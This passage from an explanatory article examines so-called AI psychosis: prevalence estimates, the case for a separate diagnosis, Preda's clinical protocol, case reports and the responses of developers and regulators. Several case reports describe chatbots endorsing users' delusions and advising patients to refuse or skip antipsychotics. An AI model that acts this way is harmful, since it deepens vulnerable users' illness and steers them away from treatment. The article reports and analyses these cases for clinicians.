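The Danish figure is about five times Vanderbilt's, but it also includes eating disorders, suicidal thoughts and other problems. Only 11 of the 38 patients had delusions as their main problem, which is 0.02% of all patients in the search and much closer to Vanderbilt's result. The Danish search was narrower, since it covered only "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and their misspellings, and it ended in June 2025. Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg". There are very likely more, but the records can't show how many, and some of the 38 patients might have become worse even without a chatbot. The same notes described 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for instance as company when lonely.

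The 185 reports can't be used to calculate a rate because they come only from people who believed a chatbot had caused harm and chose to report it. Nobody verified their accounts, and the clinicians who coded them agreed only moderately about which ones described delusions. The reports are more useful for checking Preda's description. Of the 102 that described delusions, 47 included a belief that the AI was conscious, which fits his view that this belief is common but not essential. Grandiose delusions were more common than persecutory ones (58 to 35).

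The reports also give a reason to be careful with stories about people who were perfectly healthy before they started using a chatbot. Among users who wrote about themselves, 55% mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. Relatives and friends mentioned one in only 9% of their reports, but their form had no question about it. They were also more likely than users to describe a first mental illness (59% compared with 32%). The two groups mostly described different people, so the kinds of cases may have differed, but some relatives and friends may not have known the person's history.

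OpenAI's 0.07% corresponds to about 560,000 people a week, based on ChatGPT's size in late 2025. However, the company looked for signs in messages without examining anyone, and it didn't estimate how often ChatGPT had contributed. It would count a person with long-standing schizophrenia who types out an old delusion the same way as someone whose delusion grew during the conversation.

OpenAI warns that its method produces false positives, which can easily outnumber the real cases when a condition is rare. Suppose that 100 in every million users are having such an emergency, and that the system detects 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.06% of the others, that adds about 600 people. The system would then flag about 690 people, or roughly 0.07% of users, but only 13% of those flagged would be real cases. These numbers are invented, and the real error rate could be higher or lower.

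Bergson and colleagues suggest that their figure of 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's estimates of 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. The figures are similarly small, but they don't corroborate each other, because Bergson's is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of a week's users and of messages. No published figure yet shows how many people develop psychosis because of a chatbot.

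### Does it need its own diagnosis?

In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues argue both for and against treating AI-induced psychosis as a new illness. In favour, a recognised diagnosis could prompt doctors to ask about chatbots, much as the recognition of gaming disorder drew attention to problem gaming. It could also give researchers common criteria, help regulators track cases, lead to specific treatments and put pressure on developers. The illness may also be unusual because a chatbot can actively help build a delusion. The nearest precedent may be folie à deux, in which two people share a delusion, though here a chatbot takes the place of one of them.

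A new diagnosis may be unnecessary, though. Doctors already record stresses that contribute to a psychotic episode, and heavy chatbot use could be one of them. Existing diagnoses may cover many of the cases, as they did for the Danish man. A new label might add to stigma and distract from patients whom chatbots harm in other ways, such as people with an eating disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder. It could also lead people who read about AI psychosis online, or hear about it from a chatbot, to interpret their own experiences that way.

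The case against a separate diagnosis is stronger for now. An agreed definition and routine questions about chatbot use would provide most of the benefits of one, and neither requires doctors to declare a new disease. A separate diagnosis would be more useful if it predicted something that existing ones don't, such as how long the illness will last or which treatment will work. Preda suggests that patients recover relatively quickly once they stop using the chatbot, which would be such a prediction if researchers confirmed it.

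The word "induced" is also a problem because it implies a cause. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* keeps the word, but only as a description. According to the review, the reported cases probably mix four situations: a psychotic illness in which AI is only the theme, psychosis that AI-related stress brings on in a vulnerable person, strongly held ideas that fall short of psychosis, and a mood disorder with AI-themed delusions. The word "induced" fits at most the second situation.

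A reasonable test is whether the person would have become psychotic without the chatbot. Torous gives the example of someone developing schizophrenia who begins to think a chatbot has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away would probably not prevent the schizophrenia. Preda requires that heavy use come before the symptoms, but this establishes only the order of events, not their cause.

Ms. A's history is ambiguous on this test. Pierre and colleagues concluded from her chat logs that the chatbot had clearly helped her first delusions form. But three months later she became psychotic again, largely without its encouragement, after stopping her antipsychotic, restarting the stimulant and losing sleep while travelling. She was also using ChatGPT heavily again, although she found the newer GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate". Her second episode suggests she could become psychotic without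 a chatbot that agreed with her.

The Danish man is a better candidate for an illness caused by a chatbot. He and his psychiatrist believe he would not have fallen ill without ChatGPT, and he had no known predisposition. But he was finishing a thesis while a close relative was dying and both his parents had just been diagnosed with serious illnesses. People can have a first manic episode under such strain without using a chatbot, so his case makes it plausible that ChatGPT played a causal role but can't prove it.

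The term "AI-induced" may therefore be accurate for a few patients, but it is premature for the whole group. Psychiatric News nevertheless used "AI-induced psychosis" in October 2026 to report the Vanderbilt findings, in the same article that described chatbots as rarely the catalyst. Torous would rather doctors ask whether AI was the catalyst in a patient's case than whether the patient has AI psychosis.

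## What did the report recommend, and how was it received?

Preda gave doctors a protocol although the diagnosis was still unsettled. He wrote that there appeared to be "no relevant clinical guidelines" and only limited evidence on how to assess and treat patients with AI-induced psychosis, in a passage Medscape quoted in *AI Psychosis*. The podcast calls his proposals exploratory and stresses that researchers still have to test them.

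### Questions for the patient

The protocol starts with the part of a psychiatric interview that covers work, relationships and habits. Preda wants doctors to ask about chatbots at this point, and to go beyond whether the patient uses one. According to Preda's podcast, they should find out:

1. how many hours a day the patient spends with the chatbot
2. how long the longest unbroken session lasted
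3. whether the patient uses it late at night
4. what it is for, such as emotional support or advice
5. whether it has replaced other people in the patient's life
6. whether the patient feels they are talking to another being, for example a real person or a spirit
7. whether it has ever suggested something, or strengthened a belief, that could put the patient or anyone else in danger.

Brandon, Preda's composite patient, would probably say yes if a doctor asked whether he used a chatbot, but so would millions of healthy people. The longer list of questions would reveal the late nights, the lost friends and his belief that Paul is alive.

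Patients may not volunteer that they use AI. Torous asks everyone in his practice about it, and says in the American Psychiatric Association's *What Psychiatrists Need to Know About AI with Dr. John Torous* that some had kept quiet to avoid hurting their therapist's feelings. He therefore begins by saying that many people use AI and that it has benefits and drawbacks. He guesses that about four in ten patients will then say they have used it.

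Later papers suggest some useful additions. Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest asking how far the patient trusts the chatbot and whether heavy use coincides with insomnia, intoxication or acute stress, and reading parts of the chats with the patient. It is also useful to ask which chatbot the patient uses, because models differ so much in how they respond to delusions.

The most important question to add is whether the chatbot has commented on the patient's treatment. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old man who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. After six weeks on an antipsychotic, he had barely improved. A peer-support worker who had won his trust then learned that he was spending hours a day with a chatbot he called "Noah", which agreed with him that all chemicals are poisons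 and encouraged him to skip doses. His doctors might otherwise have concluded that the drug didn't work. Preda's question about danger could uncover such advice, but a patient who thinks the drug is poison is unlikely to call advice to avoid it dangerous.

### The treatment plan

Preda recommends hospital treatment for patients who are in immediate danger, endanger others or can no longer look after themselves. He wants all patients, in hospital or not, to stop using the chatbot immediately. The podcast presents this as the most specific and important part of the treatment.

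Preda also recommends psychotherapy aimed at reality testing, in which the therapist gently questions the fixed ideas and helps the patient rebuild a boundary with the AI. The plan also includes short-term medication, with antipsychotics for the psychosis and, where needed, sedatives or anti-anxiety drugs for agitation and severe insomnia.

Apart from the ban on the chatbot, the recommended treatment is largely ordinary psychiatric care, so a doctor who follows it takes little risk even if Preda is wrong about the syndrome. The exception is the advice that antipsychotics be "short-term". Doctors usually continue them for many months after a first psychotic episode, because stopping early makes a relapse more likely. A quarter of the Vanderbilt patients whose psychosis seemed to worsen with chatbot use had schizophrenia. Doctors who assumed that these patients' illness would fade once they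 stopped using the chatbot might have ended the medication too soon.

Questioning a delusion also takes more tact than a short protocol can convey. The 19-year-old's team avoided arguing about whether Noah was right. They asked about his relationship with Noah and told him they were worried that its advice had put his health at risk. Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that validating patients' experience may help them start to rely on clinicians and family instead of AI.

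### Do patients recover faster once they stop?

According to the podcast, the case reports suggest that once patients stop using the chatbot, they regain reality testing and insight faster than people whose psychosis has other causes. Preda takes this as a sign that the chatbot was keeping the illness going. This is hard to confirm because patients often stop in hospital, where they also start medication, sleep more, lose access to drugs and have people around them all day.

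The case of the man who became manic after taking drugs shows how hard it is to separate these effects. Shah and Morrin describe his treatment in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*. He had taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event, then slept about five hours in six nights while talking at length with GPT-4o. When emergency doctors prescribed the antipsychotic olanzapine, he refused it, partly on the chatbot's advice. They detained him under mental health law, and his care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT".

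Within two weeks he was sleeping normally, his grandiose ideas had faded and he had more insight. That looks like the quick recovery Preda describes, but the patient had also agreed to take olanzapine, he was taking a sleeping pill, and the drugs from the event were out of his system.

He agreed to keep the chatbot restriction when he went home, and then entered a private hospital for six weeks. Doctors there initially found him mildly manic again, with poor insight. He stopped taking olanzapine against their advice, but recovered over the next few weeks with group therapy. His recovery didn't depend on continuous medication, but keeping him off the chatbot hadn't been enough to keep him well. The simplest explanation may be that a drug-induced episode ran its course.

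The 19-year-old kept using the chatbot, but he and his team agreed that he would delete his chat history, switch off its memory and use it only for brief supervised tasks. He also joined a peer group for social anxiety and attended four weekly sessions on how chatbots work. Over about three months, he came to hold his delusions less firmly and became disappointed with Noah for misleading him. But his doctors had also replaced his tablets with long-acting injections, so he could no longer skip a daily dose. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas report that his stability closely followed his acceptance of the injections.

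Three months is slower than two weeks, but this doesn't mean that a ban works better than limits, because the two men had different illnesses and only one had recently taken a large amount of drugs. The same problem affects Preda's comparison with psychosis from "other causes". Drug-induced psychosis often clears sooner than schizophrenia, so if many of the reported patients had drug-induced or manic episodes, that alone would make their recovery seem unusually fast.

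Both chatbots had discouraged the patient from taking an antipsychotic. Stopping or limiting chatbot use may therefore help less directly than Preda proposes, by removing a source of advice against treatment. This would be worth doing even if the chatbot had no direct effect on the delusion. To test whether stopping by itself speeds recovery, researchers would need to compare patients who stop completely with patients who only cut down, matched for diagnosis and medication. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

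### A complete stop or agreed limits?

Preda's case for an immediate stop to chatbot use follows from the loop he describes, in which even a short chat could undo some of the patient's progress. A complete ban is also easier to explain than a limit and easier for hospital staff to check.

Shah and Morrin offer a more modest defense of a temporary ban. They compare it to keeping a manic patient away from harsh noise and light, which calms the surroundings without implying that noise caused the mania. They also acknowledge that the ban limited their patient's right to receive information under the European Convention on Human Rights. They considered this justified because he was too ill to make his own decisions about the chatbot, and because the ban was temporary and regularly reviewed.

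Olisaeloka and colleagues instead recommend "structured limits on use", along with better sleep, less drug use and more support from other people. They call this pragmatic harm reduction, and don't argue explicitly against stopping completely. But they see the chatbot as only one of several causes, and think heavy use may result from early symptoms. If so, stopping chatbot use would leave much of the problem untreated.

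Limits also have a practical advantage over a ban outside hospital, where nobody can watch a patient's phone. The 19-year-old was already secretive about his chatbot use. If his team had forbidden it, he might have carried on and stopped telling them. He accepted limits he had helped to draw up, and by then he had other people to talk to.

As a gentler measure, Torous advises users to reset a chatbot's memory if a conversation passes a thousand messages or they start to have personal feelings toward it. Morrin and his colleagues suggest another, in which users write a message to themselves for the chatbot to show them if they seem to be losing touch with reality, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025). Both ideas suit people well enough to recognise a warning, but someone convinced that the chatbot is a trapped soul may see a memory reset as killing it.

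A temporary ban on chatbot use is reasonable for a patient who is acutely ill, in danger and unable to weigh the risks. For most others, it is better to start with agreed limits and move to a ban only if needed. Preda also recommends an immediate stop for outpatients with less severe illness, but there is little evidence for that.

### What developers have done

The report's best-known line is "Comfort without challenge is not care." In the podcast, it serves as a standard for any AI that claims to support mental health, which must be able to question a user's beliefs without losing their trust. Preda turned this standard into three requests to developers.

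Preda's first recommendation was that chatbots refuse delusional role-play, even if this annoys the user. In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, with help from a network of doctors. Preda's report came out the same month, so work on the update must have begun earlier and can't be credited to him. *AI Psychosis* reports that Anthropic also made its models more cautious. Newer models endorse delusions less often, but a 2026 study in *JAMA Psychiatry*, summarised in NEI's *This Month in Psychopharmacology*, found that every version of ChatGPT it tested still frequently gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to psychotic prompts.

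The manic patient's chat log shows why a simple rule against endorsing delusions would not be enough. When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, ChatGPT agreed only figuratively, saying his perception had shifted so much that reality felt upgraded. It also told him to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. A filter that looked for literal agreement might have passed these replies, although the overall message of the conversation was that he was having a spiritual awakening and wasn't ill.

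Preda also asked for better detection of suicide and violence risk, with an automatic route to human help. He thinks keyword searches miss too much and a disclaimer is not enough. OpenAI says its updated model is better at recognising a crisis and guiding people toward real-world help. That meets part of the request, but suggesting that someone call a helpline does not connect them to a person. In June 2026 Olisaeloka and colleagues were still asking for rapid connection to human support.

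Preda also wanted limits on memory. According to the podcast, a chatbot could recognise a recurring paranoid or grandiose idea and mark it as doubtful. It could then offer other explanations when the idea came up again, or at least avoid raising the idea unprompted. Companies seem to have moved the other way. Torous said in 2026 that many now switch memory on automatically because they want the chatbot to know the user. Users can often delete or disable it, but this relies on the judgement of people who may be losing it.

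This request also has a drawback that the podcast doesn't discuss. To mark a belief as possibly delusional, a company would have to keep something close to a psychiatric note about the user. Torous warns that conversations with a chatbot are not private in the way that conversations with a doctor are. The company could avoid this problem by not storing such beliefs at all, but then the chatbot couldn't notice when a suspicion returned week after week.

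### What professional bodies and governments have done

Preda called for formal guidelines from the American Psychiatric Association, the American Medical Association and the World Psychiatric Association. His own association, the American Psychiatric Association, seemed closest to producing them. In December 2025 its officials told Medscape that a comprehensive resource on AI in psychiatric practice would come out in spring 2026.

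The American Psychiatric Association doesn't appear to have issued the guidance. On 9 April 2026 its chief executive said in its *Survey of APA Members About AI Use in Practice* (2026) that it was still "actively developing the guidance". In June 2026 the topics listed in its online guide, *Artificial Intelligence in Psychiatric Care*, included privacy, note-taking software and AI prescribing, but not psychosis linked to chatbots. The association has also set up a council on digital health, which Torous chairs. In the podcast about the council's work, he said it was "going to be delivering on" education for psychiatrists.

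In a survey of more than 2,000 of the association's members in January and February 2026, 80% were very or moderately concerned that mental health professionals lack adequate training in AI, and 86% supported evidence-based standards for mental health apps. These answers concern AI in general, so they don't show whether members accept Preda's syndrome or want a protocol for it.

In April 2026, the American Medical Association wrote to the chairs of three congressional committees asking for safeguards on chatbots in mental health care, according to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *AMA urges safeguards for AI mental health tools* (2026). Like Preda, the association distinguished well-designed, purpose-built tools from products without safety protocols. Its letter was not treatment guidance for doctors, and no guideline from the World Psychiatric Association has come to light either.

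Organisations that Preda didn't name have also acted. Social Work Today reported that the American Psychological Association, a separate body for psychologists, advised clinicians to ask patients about their use of chatbots and wellness apps. The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry's *Policy Statement on the Role of AI* (June 2026) called for public funding to train clinicians and for rules on oversight and disclosure. The German psychiatric association, DGPPN, asked for clear standards in *KI in der Psychiatrie* (2026). Advice to ask patients routinely about AI use is becoming common, but there is no agreed treatment protocol.

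The law has moved more slowly than Preda hoped. According to the podcast, he called the European Union's AI Act a significant effort because it classifies health-related AI as high-risk, which brings duties on transparency, oversight and risk management. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that the EU had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Even then, the duties may not cover the products that worry Preda most, because whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, and companies market companion apps for friendship and ChatGPT as a general assistant.

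*AI Psychosis* lists Utah, Illinois, Nevada and California among the US states that had taken early steps, such as limiting AI therapy and protecting young users. A presidential order of 11 December 2025 signalled that the federal government would challenge state rules on AI. The order left existing laws in place but made their future less certain.

### Who took up the report

The clearest early response came from Medscape, a news service for doctors, which quoted Preda in a December 2025 article and combined his advice with other proposals. The article advised doctors to ask about chatbot use as routinely as they ask about sleep, explain to patients that chatbots predict text, and watch for patients who withdraw from people or believe the AI is sentient. On its blog, the technology company Plus91 (2025) repeated the advice to screen for heavy chatbot use.

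Medscape, however, softened the protocol by leaving out the immediate stop to chatbot use. It instead advised doctors to help patients set limits on when and how they use chatbots, especially during distress or insomnia. It also told doctors outside psychiatry to rule out medical causes and refer patients promptly, which is sensible because infections, drugs and neurological illness can all cause psychosis. Medscape's version was therefore closer to what Olisaeloka and colleagues recommended six months later.

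The clearest sign of academic influence is those researchers' June 2026 paper. They cite Preda five times, mainly for the symptoms, the comparison with monomania and the use of "AI psychosis" as a provisional label, but not for treatment. They also cite him, alongside another source, for reports that link chatbots to psychiatric crises and suicide. Preda took his evidence on that point largely from newspapers, so the citation adds no new cases, though a reader who sees it in a psychiatric journal could easily think it does.

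The treatment papers show no such influence. Neither Palaniyappan and Krishnadas nor Shah and Morrin cite Preda, although both teams restricted a patient's chatbot use and explained the limits of chatbots to him. They seem to have reached measures similar to Preda's independently, from general principles such as harm reduction and a calm environment. This agreement makes the measures look more sensible.

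Other responses mostly repeated his argument. A blog on ethics and psychology reprinted the opening of Preda's report on 9 December 2025, called it "crucial" and urged governments to classify such chatbots as high-risk. Psychiatric News linked to the report in October 2026 beneath its article on the Vanderbilt study, but Preda edits that newspaper, so the link is weak evidence of how others judged his work.

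The subject of "AI psychosis" attracted far more attention than the report did. The American Psychological Association's magazine covered it in *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (September 2026). A speaker at the Psych Congress Elevate conference called AI-induced psychosis an emerging syndrome, according to HMP Global Learning Network. Neither example by itself shows that Preda was influential, since newspapers and other psychiatrists were discussing the problem before he published.

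No detailed rebuttal of the report appears to exist. Critics such as Torous have questioned the label and the idea of a new illness, but they were addressing the wider debate rather than Preda's report. The lack of a rebuttal doesn't mean psychiatrists accept his proposals, since he published them in a newspaper as provisional ideas, and researchers have had more reason to study patients and chat logs than to argue with him.
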